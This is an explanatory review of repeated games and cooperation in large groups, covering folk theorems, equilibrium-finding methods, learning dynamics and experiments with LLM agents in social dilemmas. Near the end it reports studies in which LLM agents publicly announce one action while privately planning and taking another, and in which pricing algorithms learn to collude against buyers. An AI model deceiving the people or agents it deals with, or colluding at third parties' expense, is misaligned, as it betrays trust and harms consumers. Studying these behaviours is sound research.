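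Large groups that do cooperate often monitor their members and punish the individuals who cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors their sales and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. It doesn't seem to rely on the fear that one cheat will start a price war.

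Economists studying rural western Kenya have also linked cooperation to pressure on individuals. Wolitzky describes a study that found lower school funding and worse-maintained wells in areas with more ethnic diversity. School committee minutes from those areas also recorded fewer attempts to press parents who were behind on their fees. But neither case separates the effect of the kind of punishment from the effects of other differences between groups. An experiment could do that by giving large groups the same limited information and letting some groups punish only individuals and others punish only the whole group.

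### Meeting strangers

In a large population, a player may face a different partner in every round. The standard model has N players who split into random pairs each round and play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player sees only what their current partner does. In the anonymous version, players don't know who their partner is, so they can't punish a specific player for defecting earlier.

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that such a population can still cooperate in a Nash equilibrium. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone from then on. One defection therefore spreads through the population and eventually hurts the player who started it. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so most of a population of 1,000 is defecting after about a dozen rounds, and most of a population of a million after a little over twenty. A punishment that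 far off can still deter patient players, but at δ = 0.8 the game would usually end before then.

The threat can fail because a patient player who meets the first defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, since defecting would spread defection and spoil their own future meetings. Glenn Ellison solved this in 1994 with a milder punishment, for example by letting a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time. He made the punishment just severe enough that a player gains nothing by defecting first. A player gains less by cooperating once others have begun to defect, so a player who meets a defector prefers to defect too.

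Ellison's version also survives rare mistakes in a population of a given size. Wolitzky points out that it fails if the population grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky later proved a full folk theorem for anonymous populations, using much more complicated strategies.

Wolitzky considers these results too optimistic because they assume that every player is rational and follows the plan, whereas a large population probably includes a few players who always defect. Suppose each player independently has some small probability of being one of these defectors. Then in a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs are close to what they would be if everyone defected, in every Nash equilibrium and for every discount factor.

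The proof relies on one extra defector being hard to detect in a large group. Suppose each of 1,000 players has a 1% chance of being someone who always defects. The chance of exactly ten such players is 12.6%, and the chance of eleven is 11.4%. If a rational player starts to defect in every round, a population with ten looks like one with eleven. Since the two populations are almost equally likely, a plan can't punish the second much more harshly than the first. Others will therefore play almost the same way whether the rational player always defects or follows the plan, and defecting gives that player a higher payoff in each round. So the plan can be an equilibrium only if rational players following it also defect nearly all the time.

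Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often enough. Each pair can then play its own grim trigger, and a few players who always defect disrupt cooperation only in their own pairs. But in a population of 1,000, a given pair meets once in 999 rounds on average. At δ = 0.99 the game lasts about 100 rounds, so most pairs never meet twice. When (1 − δ)N is large, cooperation collapses again. Each player learns one bit per round about one partner, so learning enough about everybody would take a number of rounds proportional to N. Cooperation still collapses if players also see the latest actions of a few random strangers, as long as the number of strangers stays fixed while the population grows.

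Gossip makes cooperation easier to sustain in large groups. If partners can tell each other what they know about everyone else before they play, the information they share in each conversation can grow with N. Patient players can then sustain cooperation as long as (1 − δ)log N is small, which is a much weaker requirement than (1 − δ)N being small. In a population of 1,000 at δ = 0.99, for example, (1 − δ)N is 10, while (1 − δ)log N is 0.07.

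A record of the current partner's past conduct can sustain cooperation even in an infinite population, because players don't need to know about anyone else. Platforms such as eBay provide this record through ratings, but ratings depend on honest reports. Researchers found strong evidence that in 2006 and 2007, when eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings. In 2008, eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers, so sellers could no longer rate buyers negatively in return. A later section covers reputation among LLM agents.

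Players can also escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name, so no punishment can leave them worse off than a newcomer. If players sometimes make mistakes, this weaker punishment limits how much they can gain from cooperating, however patient they are. A community can get close to that limit if new members always cooperate and established members sometimes defect against them. A cheat who rejoins then has to go through the same unfavourable period as any other newcomer.

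## How do analysts find the stable outcomes of a particular game?

Most of the plans considered so far, such as grim trigger and the one-round penance, were found by guessing a plan and then checking that no player gains by departing from it. This method can prove that an outcome is stable, but a failed check doesn't prove that it is unstable, because a plan nobody has thought of might still support it. Analysts have more systematic methods for finding every stable outcome, and others for predicting which one a particular group will reach.

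### Today's payoff and a promise

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, gave the standard method for finding all of them. It starts from the stage game and δ, and works with payoffs instead of strategies. A player's average payoff has two parts:

average payoff = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × promised payoff.

The promised payoff is the player's average payoff from the next round on. It can depend on what everyone does in the current round, so it can be lower for a player who deviates. The analyst lists every feasible payoff profile and then repeats three steps.

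1. For each profile, look for actions today and promises from the list that together produce it.
2. Check that no player gains by choosing a different action today and then getting the worst promise on the list.
3. Cross out every profile that fails.

In the token game at δ = 0.8, the first list includes a profile that gives A 0.5 and the other two players 1.5 each. This profile requires A to contribute alone today and expect the same in every later round. If A keeps the token instead, A gets 1 today and a promise of at least 0.5 from later rounds, for an average of at least 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The analyst crosses the profile out because A does better by keeping. The same argument removes every profile that gives any player less than 0.6.

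Removing those profiles raises the worst available promise from 0.5 to 0.6, so the next pass is stricter. The table tracks two other profiles. In the first, all three players always contribute, and each gets 1.5. In the second, only B and C contribute, and each of them gets 1.

| Pass | Worst promise available | Payoff from keeping when all contribute | B's payoff from keeping when only B and C contribute |
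|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.895 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Full contribution survives every pass because a player always gets less than 1.5 by keeping. The other profile fails on the eighth pass, when B can get more than 1 by keeping. At δ = 0.4, full contribution survives the first pass, when a player gets 1.4 by keeping, but fails on the second, when a player gets 1.52 by keeping.

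The list shrinks towards the exact set of subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs, though this may take infinitely many passes. Analysts can also show that particular profiles are equilibrium payoffs without these passes, by finding a short list where promises from the list can support every profile on it. When δ is at least 1/2, one such list has two profiles, one in which everyone gets 1.5 and one in which everyone gets 1. Grim trigger is the plan that supports them.

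The method also works when players see only a public signal, such as an announcement that a token is missing, because the promises can depend on the signal. It doesn't work when each player sees something different, because the players may disagree about which promise applies. It is also hard to use for large groups, because the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Like the folk theorem, the method doesn't predict which outcome the players will reach.

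### How hard the search is

Sometimes analysts need only one equilibrium. *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) presents an algorithm that finds one quickly for any two players who care about their long-run average payoff. The algorithm computes each player's minmax payoff and looks for a mix of outcomes that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. The players then cycle through those outcomes, and if one departs from the cycle, the other punishes them for long enough to cancel the gain.

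With three or more players, no fast algorithm is likely to work for every game. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008), Borgs and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-shot game, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Part of the difficulty is that two players who randomise independently may have no quick way to compute the harshest punishment they can threaten to impose on a third.

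This result is about the worst case. The token game is easy at any size, because the harshest punishment is simply to keep.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2014) replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* by modelling players as programs with limited computing power that can remember things between rounds, and by assuming that public-key encryption is secure. Players punishing a deviator can then agree on a secret and use it to coordinate actions that look random to the deviator. These coordinated punishments are easy to compute, so a computer can quickly find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. The assumption of limited computing power suits AI agents well, but a deviator that could break the encryption could also predict its punishment.

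The number of players may be unknown. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reach together*, study players who share one goal and need a single plan that succeeds for any number of players. In one of their examples, the players have two kinds of joint move. Suppose the first succeeds for groups of 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the second for any group two smaller than a size the plan already covers. Together, the two kinds of move cover every group size. If the first kind instead succeeded for groups of 1, 5, 9 and so on, the plan would cover only odd sizes.

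Bertrand and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the known methods can take exponentially long. The players all want the same thing, so the difficulty does not come from their incentives.

### Learning from regret

Real players don't usually compute an equilibrium before they start. They adjust as they go, and theorists ask where different rules for adjusting lead.

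Under one family of rules, each player tracks its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round, given what the others did. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. A player can do this by starting with equal weights on all actions and, after each round, multiplying each weight by a factor that grows with what that action would have earned.

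If every player uses a no-regret rule, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In these, as in correlated equilibria, each player receives a private signal, but compares obeying it only with committing to one action before seeing it. The test is therefore weaker. If a is the combination of actions that the signals recommend, no player i can gain by committing to any action a_i′:

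average of u_i(a) ≥ average of u_i(a_i′, a_−i).

In the token game, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for everyone to keep their tokens, because keeping is better for each player whatever the others do. No-regret learners therefore stop contributing, even if the game continues forever.

Regret calculations hold the other players' past actions fixed. Suppose a player has contributed for 100 rounds alongside two grim-trigger players. Its regret is half a point per round, because keeping would have brought 2 points each time if the others had still contributed. In fact, they would have stopped contributing after the first time it kept. No-regret learning is a better guide when players choose among whole strategies, because the payoffs then include how the others respond.

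### Learning what the others will do

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, assume that Bayesian players start with probabilities for the complete strategies the others might be using, update them after every round and play a best reply. The key condition, called a grain of truth, is that no player's initial beliefs rule out anything that can actually happen. The players' forecasts then become accurate along the path that play takes, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

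Players' starting beliefs can decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose each of the three token holders thinks the other two either both play grim trigger or both always keep their tokens. At δ = 0.8, a player who puts a probability of 0.3 on both others playing grim trigger expects to average 1.08 from grim trigger and 1.06 from keeping. If all three hold that belief, they all contribute in every round. At a probability of 0.2, grim trigger averages 1.02 and keeping 1.04, so they all keep. In both cases, they predict one another perfectly from the second round on.

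John Nachbar showed that the conditions can contradict each other. If players must both learn the truth and respond perfectly after every possible history, the strategies they can learn may not include the ones they would play. In 2022, Thomas Norman found that accurate forecasts and good replies along the path the game takes are enough, except in a class of games with strongly opposed interests.

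### "Reasonably reasoning" AI agents

LLM agents don't reliably choose the best reply to their own beliefs, so Kalai and Lehrer's result doesn't apply to them directly. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) replaces exact best replies with a rule in which the agent randomly draws one guess about the others' strategies, according to the probabilities it gives them, and plays a best reply to that guess.

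If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two independent guesses would differ. For example, if an agent assigns 90% probability to one strategy and 10% to another, two guesses would differ 18% of the time, so it loses at most 0.18. The loss disappears as evidence accumulates and the guesses agree.

The theorem says that play eventually comes close to what an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game would produce. It rests on these assumptions:

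- Every agent sees all past actions and knows the payoffs. A second version lets agents learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.
- Each agent chooses its guesses from a finite menu that includes the strategies the others are really using.
- Play eventually rules out the wrong guesses, except for those that make no difference to the agent's decision.
- Each agent carries out the plan it selects.
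- At least one player can announce an action, let the others reply in their own interest and still get its minmax payoff. A token holder can do this by announcing that it will keep. In matching pennies nobody can, because the opponent would exploit the announcement.

The menu assumption is demanding because the other agents are also guessing and replanning, so a short menu has to contain an accurate description of their whole way of learning. The theorem also doesn't establish how long convergence takes or which equilibrium the agents reach.

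Kang separately proves that agents that predict only the next move and respond to that prediction end up at an equilibrium of the stage game. In the token game, this means that everyone keeps.

The experiments paired copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each match had 200 guaranteed rounds, then a 75% chance of continuing after each round. In the cooperative tests, the prompt described a cooperative plan and encouraged each agent to expect the other to follow it. The table shows how often play matched the target in rounds 190 to 200, with 20 runs per game.

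| Target | Direct choice | Predict the next move, then act | Guess a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| The cooperative plan, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The cooperative plan, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The test in the first row is easy to pass because mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as a success. It also covers only what the agents did, not whether they would have punished a deviation. The second row shows a large effect of planning ahead, but the planning agents had considerable help. They knew the cooperative plan in advance, and the procedure built around the model simulated candidate strategies and picked the one that earned most. The experiment shows that such agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is much weaker evidence that they would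 find one themselves, or keep to it in a larger group or with a different model.

### Following the shares of strategies

Replicator dynamics describes a whole population instead of individual learners. An analyst needs a list of strategies, the payoffs when they meet and the share of the population that starts with each. With grim trigger and permanent keeping at δ = 0.8, the average payoffs in the token game are these:

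| The other two players | Grim trigger gets | Permanent keeping gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both play grim trigger | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| One plays each | 1 | 1.1 |
| Both always keep | 0.9 | 1 |

If x is the share of grim-trigger players and groups of three form at random, grim trigger earns an average of 0.9 + 0.2x + 0.4x² and keeping earns an average of 1 + 0.2x. In each generation, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. At a 60% share, grim trigger earns 1.164 against an average of 1.146, so its share rises to 60.9%. At a 40% share, it earns 1.044 against an average of 1.066, so its share falls to 39.2%.

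| Generation | Grim trigger's share, starting at 40% | Grim trigger's share, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 73% |
| 20 | 16% | 91% |
| 30 | 7% | 99% |

The difference between the two payoffs is 0.4x² − 0.1, which is zero at x = 0.5. This tipping point equals the 50% confidence in each partner that a player needed before joining a group of three. By generation 30, the average payoff is 1.48 in the population that started at 60% and 1.01 in the other. If δ rises to 0.9, the tipping point falls to x = 1/3, and grim trigger takes over in both populations.

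The calculation includes only the strategies on the list, which here leaves out unconditional contributors, who can drift into a cooperative population and make it possible for keepers to spread. It also assumes a population so large that chance doesn't matter, although small random changes could decide the outcome near the tipping point.

### Building a game from simulations

An analyst can work out the payoff table for two simple strategies by hand. No formula gives the payoffs for LLM agents, so researchers measure those payoffs by running matches. This is called empirical game analysis.

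1. Choose the agents to compare.
2. Run every possible line-up several times and record each agent's average payoff.
3. Treat the results as a new game, the meta-game, in which each move is a choice of agent.
4. Look for equilibria of the meta-game, rank the agents or let their shares evolve.

The second step takes much more work as groups grow. If the order of the seats doesn't matter, six agents can fill the three seats of the token game in 56 ways, but they could fill ten seats in 3,003 ways.

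Tewolde and colleagues do this with six LLM agents. Every match lasts 15 rounds, because stopping matches at random would add noise, and the researchers weight later rounds by the probability that play would have reached them. They estimate that this changes payoffs by at most 4.2% of the stage game's payoff range. They then start with equal shares of all six agents and run 1,000 steps of a gradual version of replicator dynamics. This adaptation can change how agents rank. In one public goods test, an agent that came second when shares were equal finished second-worst against the adapted population.

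When every strategy starts with an equal share of the population, the result can depend on which agents the researchers included. Suppose the list contains grim trigger, an exact copy of it and permanent keeping. Grim trigger and its copy then start with two-thirds of the population, which is above the tipping point, and cooperation takes over. If the copy is of permanent keeping instead, grim trigger starts with one-third, below the tipping point, and dies out. A list of LLM agents may also contain near-copies, since two versions of a model can behave very similarly.

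*Deviation Ratings* (2025) ranks agents in a way that adding copies of an agent doesn't affect. It takes the meta-game's payoff table, which can cover any number of players, and uses linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation technique, to find the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium. This is the lottery over line-ups that makes committing to any one agent in advance as unattractive as possible. An agent's rating is the change in a player's average payoff from committing to that agent instead of following the lottery, so the best agents are those that reduce the payoff least.

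In the small game above, the strictest lottery assigns grim trigger to everyone a quarter of the time and permanent keeping to everyone the rest of the time. A player who follows the lottery averages 1.125. A player who commits to either strategy instead averages 1.05, so both strategies have a rating of −0.075. The tie makes sense, because each strategy is the best reply to itself, but an analyst can't use it to predict whether a particular population will end up cooperating.

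The stable outcomes of a meta-game also depend on which agents it includes, so an outcome that is stable among six models may not be stable after a newly built seventh is added.

### Players who feel losses more than gains

The methods so far assume that every player maximises its average payoff. That is a natural model of many AI systems, but people often judge results against a reference point, such as what they are used to, and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. They also tend to overweight small probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built these patterns into prospect theory. With their usual estimates, a gain of g points feels like g^0.88, a loss of g points feels 2.25 times as large, and a 10% chance of a gain is weighted as about 19%.

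Loss aversion could help cooperation in the token game. Suppose a player is used to the payoff of 1.5 from full contribution. Keeping the token once brings a gain of half a point, which feels like 0.54, and then a loss of half a point in every later round, which feels like 1.22 each time. The patience threshold for grim trigger therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. But this assumes the player never gets used to the lower payoff, since the losses would then stop hurting.

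A game may also have no Nash equilibrium if its players have the preferences prospect theory describes. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise, and a player with these preferences may always prefer a single action to a mixture. Theorists can restore an equilibrium by treating the mixture as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. Games like the one-shot token game, in which one action is always better, don't have this problem.

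In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated games between AI and human players. Their AI agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest average payoff. One simulated human also learns by trial and error but chooses according to prospect theory. The other, an "aware" human, knows the payoffs from the start and picks the action that would be best if the opponent replied in its own interest. The agents played seven two-player games for 50,000 steps each, either with no memory or remembering the last two rounds.

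In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairings ended in mutual defection, even when the agents had memory. The results varied more in games where the players have to coordinate. In a game where each player prefers a different meeting place, the aware human got their favourite against every learner when the agents had no memory. Two aware humans each went to their own favourite place and got nothing. In Chicken, two aware humans never yielded and suffered the worst outcome in every round.

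Loss aversion probably explains little of these last results. The aware human expects its opponent to adapt and never changes its own strategy if the opponent doesn't, so a payoff maximiser with the same rule would also beat learners and clash with players like itself. Waldner and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either the AI agent or the learning human when the two played each other. No people took part, and the simulations didn't include public goods games.

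## What do AI agents do when they play repeated group games?

Early experiments suggested that LLM agents were bad at cooperating. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues used a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents draw on a common resource, such as fish in a lake, that regrows only if they leave enough behind. The most successful model kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled to cooperate in a repeated public goods game, while some models without that training did well. Developers have since released several generations of newer models.

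In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues revised the finding about reasoning. The newer models they tested nearly always kept their tokens in a one-shot token game. These models also defected in other one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The researchers suggest this may be because developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Guzman Piedrahita's agents played repeatedly and could pay to punish free-riders, so reasoning may still matter in longer games.

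### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues used the one-shot games as a baseline for comparing mechanisms that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions only A0, A1 and so on.

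The agents played four dilemmas. Three were for two players: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The fourth was the three-player token game. The researchers combined the dilemmas with four mechanisms:

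- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** The chance of another round is the same, but partners change every round. Agents see their new partners' recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the agents those partners had met.
- **Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, and the agents vote on the proposals. Each can then let the winning mediator choose its action, which depends on how many agents have delegated.
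- **Contracts.** Each agent proposes a set of payments attached to actions. The winning proposal takes effect only if everyone signs it.

In the token game, a suitable mediator contributes for everyone if all three players delegate to it and keeps the tokens otherwise. A player who refuses to delegate then gets at most 1 point instead of 1.5. A suitable contract pays each contributor 1 point, half from each of the other two players. A contributor still loses half a point in the game itself but receives 1 from the contract, so contributing is better whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player gets 1.5.

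In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, though the simpler version of reputation does so only in a Nash equilibrium that may rest on threats nobody would carry out. The agents did much better with some mechanisms than with others. The scores in the next table are average payoffs, not cooperation rates, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

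| Mechanism | Score over all four games | Score after replicator dynamics | Token game payoff | Token game payoff after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Reputation, partners' records | 0.32 | Not calculated | 1.09 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not calculated | 1.05 | Not calculated |
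| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

Contracts did well partly because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the token game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the tokens, no matter what the others did. Mediators needed agents to delegate to them, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do so even when the mediator had won the vote.

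Some agents also signed contracts that hurt them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 in the token game with contracts, less than a player can guarantee by refusing to sign and keeping its token. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Both averages varied widely between repetitions, and the researchers ran each line-up only three times.

### Why the third player matters

With repetition alone, the agents got only a third of the way from 1 to 1.5 in the token game, which is played in groups. On the same scale, they scored 0.77 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the two-player trust game. The overall score of 0.59 therefore reflects how the agents play in pairs more than how they play in groups.

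Doubt about the other players could explain part of the difference. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger is worth playing if a player is at least 25% sure that its partner is playing it too, whereas the token game requires 50% confidence in each partner. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often kept their tokens in the first round, before they had seen any other player do so.

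Results were worse when agents changed partners. Under the reputation mechanism, agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Fuller records were also slightly harmful on balance, although in theory they should help by showing whom a player was facing. Without that information, a player who keeps a token to punish a known cheat looks like a cheat. The agents may not have handled the longer histories well.

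The agents also did not respond to longer expected games as theory would suggest, even though a longer future gives them more to lose by defecting. The researchers also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation hardly changed under repetition, and under reputation it tended to be lower when the game was likely to last longer.

The most encouraging result is the rise in cooperation after replicator dynamics. Agents that cooperated with one another displaced those that didn't, and even repetition alone led to nearly full cooperation. In the final population of the repeated token game, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning would average 1.50 and GPT-5.2 only 1.29. But different starting shares of the agents could have led to a different result, as they do with grim trigger and permanent keeping.

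### Fixed habits in a group of six

An agent that contributes every time looks cooperative when it plays with copies of itself, whether or not it has weighed the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test that can distinguish the two cases. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p.

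An equal share of the target is 20 units. If the other five players give theirs, a player who also gives 20 keeps 20 for certain. A player who gives nothing makes the group miss the target and keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. For a player who cares about average payoffs, contributing is worthwhile if

20 ≥ 40(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 1/2. Below that, the whole group does best to contribute nothing. Above it, reaching the target is best, although contributing nothing remains an equilibrium at every risk short of certainty. Knowing the last round doesn't unravel cooperation here, as it does in the token game, because a contribution in round ten can decide whether everyone keeps their savings.

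The researchers chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, rather than each developer's strongest. The main prompt described a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, but it did not state the agent's own goal. The next table shows how groups of six copies of the same model did at 11 risk levels, with ten games at each. The best possible payoff averages 25.5.

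| Model | Units given per player when there is no risk | Games that reach the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok gave close to an equal share at every positive level of risk, so they contributed about as much to prevent a 10% risk as a 90% one. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only lower their payoff and helped nobody. Grok's groups always succeeded, but they kept contributing long after the pool was full. Qwen's groups nearly always failed because most agents contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

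Removing the moral language from the prompt changed little, but adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" had a much larger effect. With no risk, this instruction cut Claude's average contribution from about 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from about 20 to 1.4, but Grok's stayed near 37. Even with the instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at 10% risk to giving an equal share at 90%. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified which strategy paid more at each risk level, but this barely affected how they played.

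A very risk-averse agent might reasonably contribute at any positive risk, but risk aversion can't explain contributing when there is no risk or after the outcome is settled. Huynh and colleagues tested the second case by placing one model beside five simple programs. When the programs always contributed 4 units, they reached the target without the model's help. Grok still gave an average of 16 units after the target was reached, and Qwen gave 8. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of this may be due to addition errors.

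Mixing the models showed that an exact equal split fails easily when one agent contributes less than its share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the other agents didn't make up for the contribution that Qwen skipped in the last round. Groups that habitually contributed more than needed could still reach the target without it.

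These mixed games also qualify the hopeful result from replicator dynamics. Within a group, a player who contributes less earns more than the others, since they all face the same risk. If the six agents in a group are the entire population and copy whoever earns more, Qwen spreads. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picks a model at random.

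In a population of 30 that forms random groups, an agent's earnings also depend on how well its groups do. Selection then favours Gemini at moderate and high risk. This switch appears once the population is one or two agents larger than a single group, but some changes in assumptions, such as leaving out one of the models, remove it. So whether competition between agents helps cooperation depends on whom each agent is compared with.

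### What agents announce and what they do

Agents that can talk might agree on a plan before they act. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how closely agents keep to what they announce. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, whose developers have since released newer models. The researchers prompted agents to maximise their own outcome. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. After the round, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

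How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did in 62% of choices in a game where one volunteer must take a loss for the whole group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97% across the games. In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had usually stated the intended deception in their private plans. The planning prompt may have encouraged this because it had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say.

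AI agents can break their word and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a diner always gains individually by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements about what they would order. The GPT agents promised cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones almost every time and got 2.99.

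When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, they learned to be honest but not to cooperate. In the first round, most announced that they would order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth, they truthfully announced that they would order expensive meals. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but everyone's payoff stayed at 2.

A single Llama agent did badly in mixed groups. Among four GPT agents it averaged 0.82, while each of them averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and didn't close. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's results worse.

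Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. But Llama also ordered cheap meals in all-Llama groups, where the announcements were for expensive ones. It may just tend to order the cheap meal, which the other models exploit. The gaps were also much smaller outside this game, at most 0.45 in the public goods game.

### Differences between developers and versions

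How often AI agents cooperate seems to vary by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games that reward coordination, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

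These matches had two players and, in the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round. By backward induction, selfish players should defect throughout. Three models handled the end of the game very differently:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Gemini's pattern resembles the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates until a good reputation has little left to offer. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. The instructions could also affect how the models play. The sample prompt in Affonso's paper gives the payoffs and the number of rounds but no goal. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, told agents to maximise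 their own points and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in one-shot games.

Cooperation also changed between model versions. It rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. It fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that has tested a group of agents can't assume that the group will behave the same way after an upgrade. All three developers have since released newer models, so these results may already be out of date.

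### Algorithms that set prices

The evidence on stable cooperation between algorithms began with much simpler programs, which cooperated as sellers at the buyers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning. These algorithms estimate the long-run profit from each price, given recent prices. They usually charge the price with the highest estimate but sometimes try another. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

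After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the AI sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level. Two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. Collusion weakened but persisted in larger groups, with three sellers capturing 64% and four capturing 56%.

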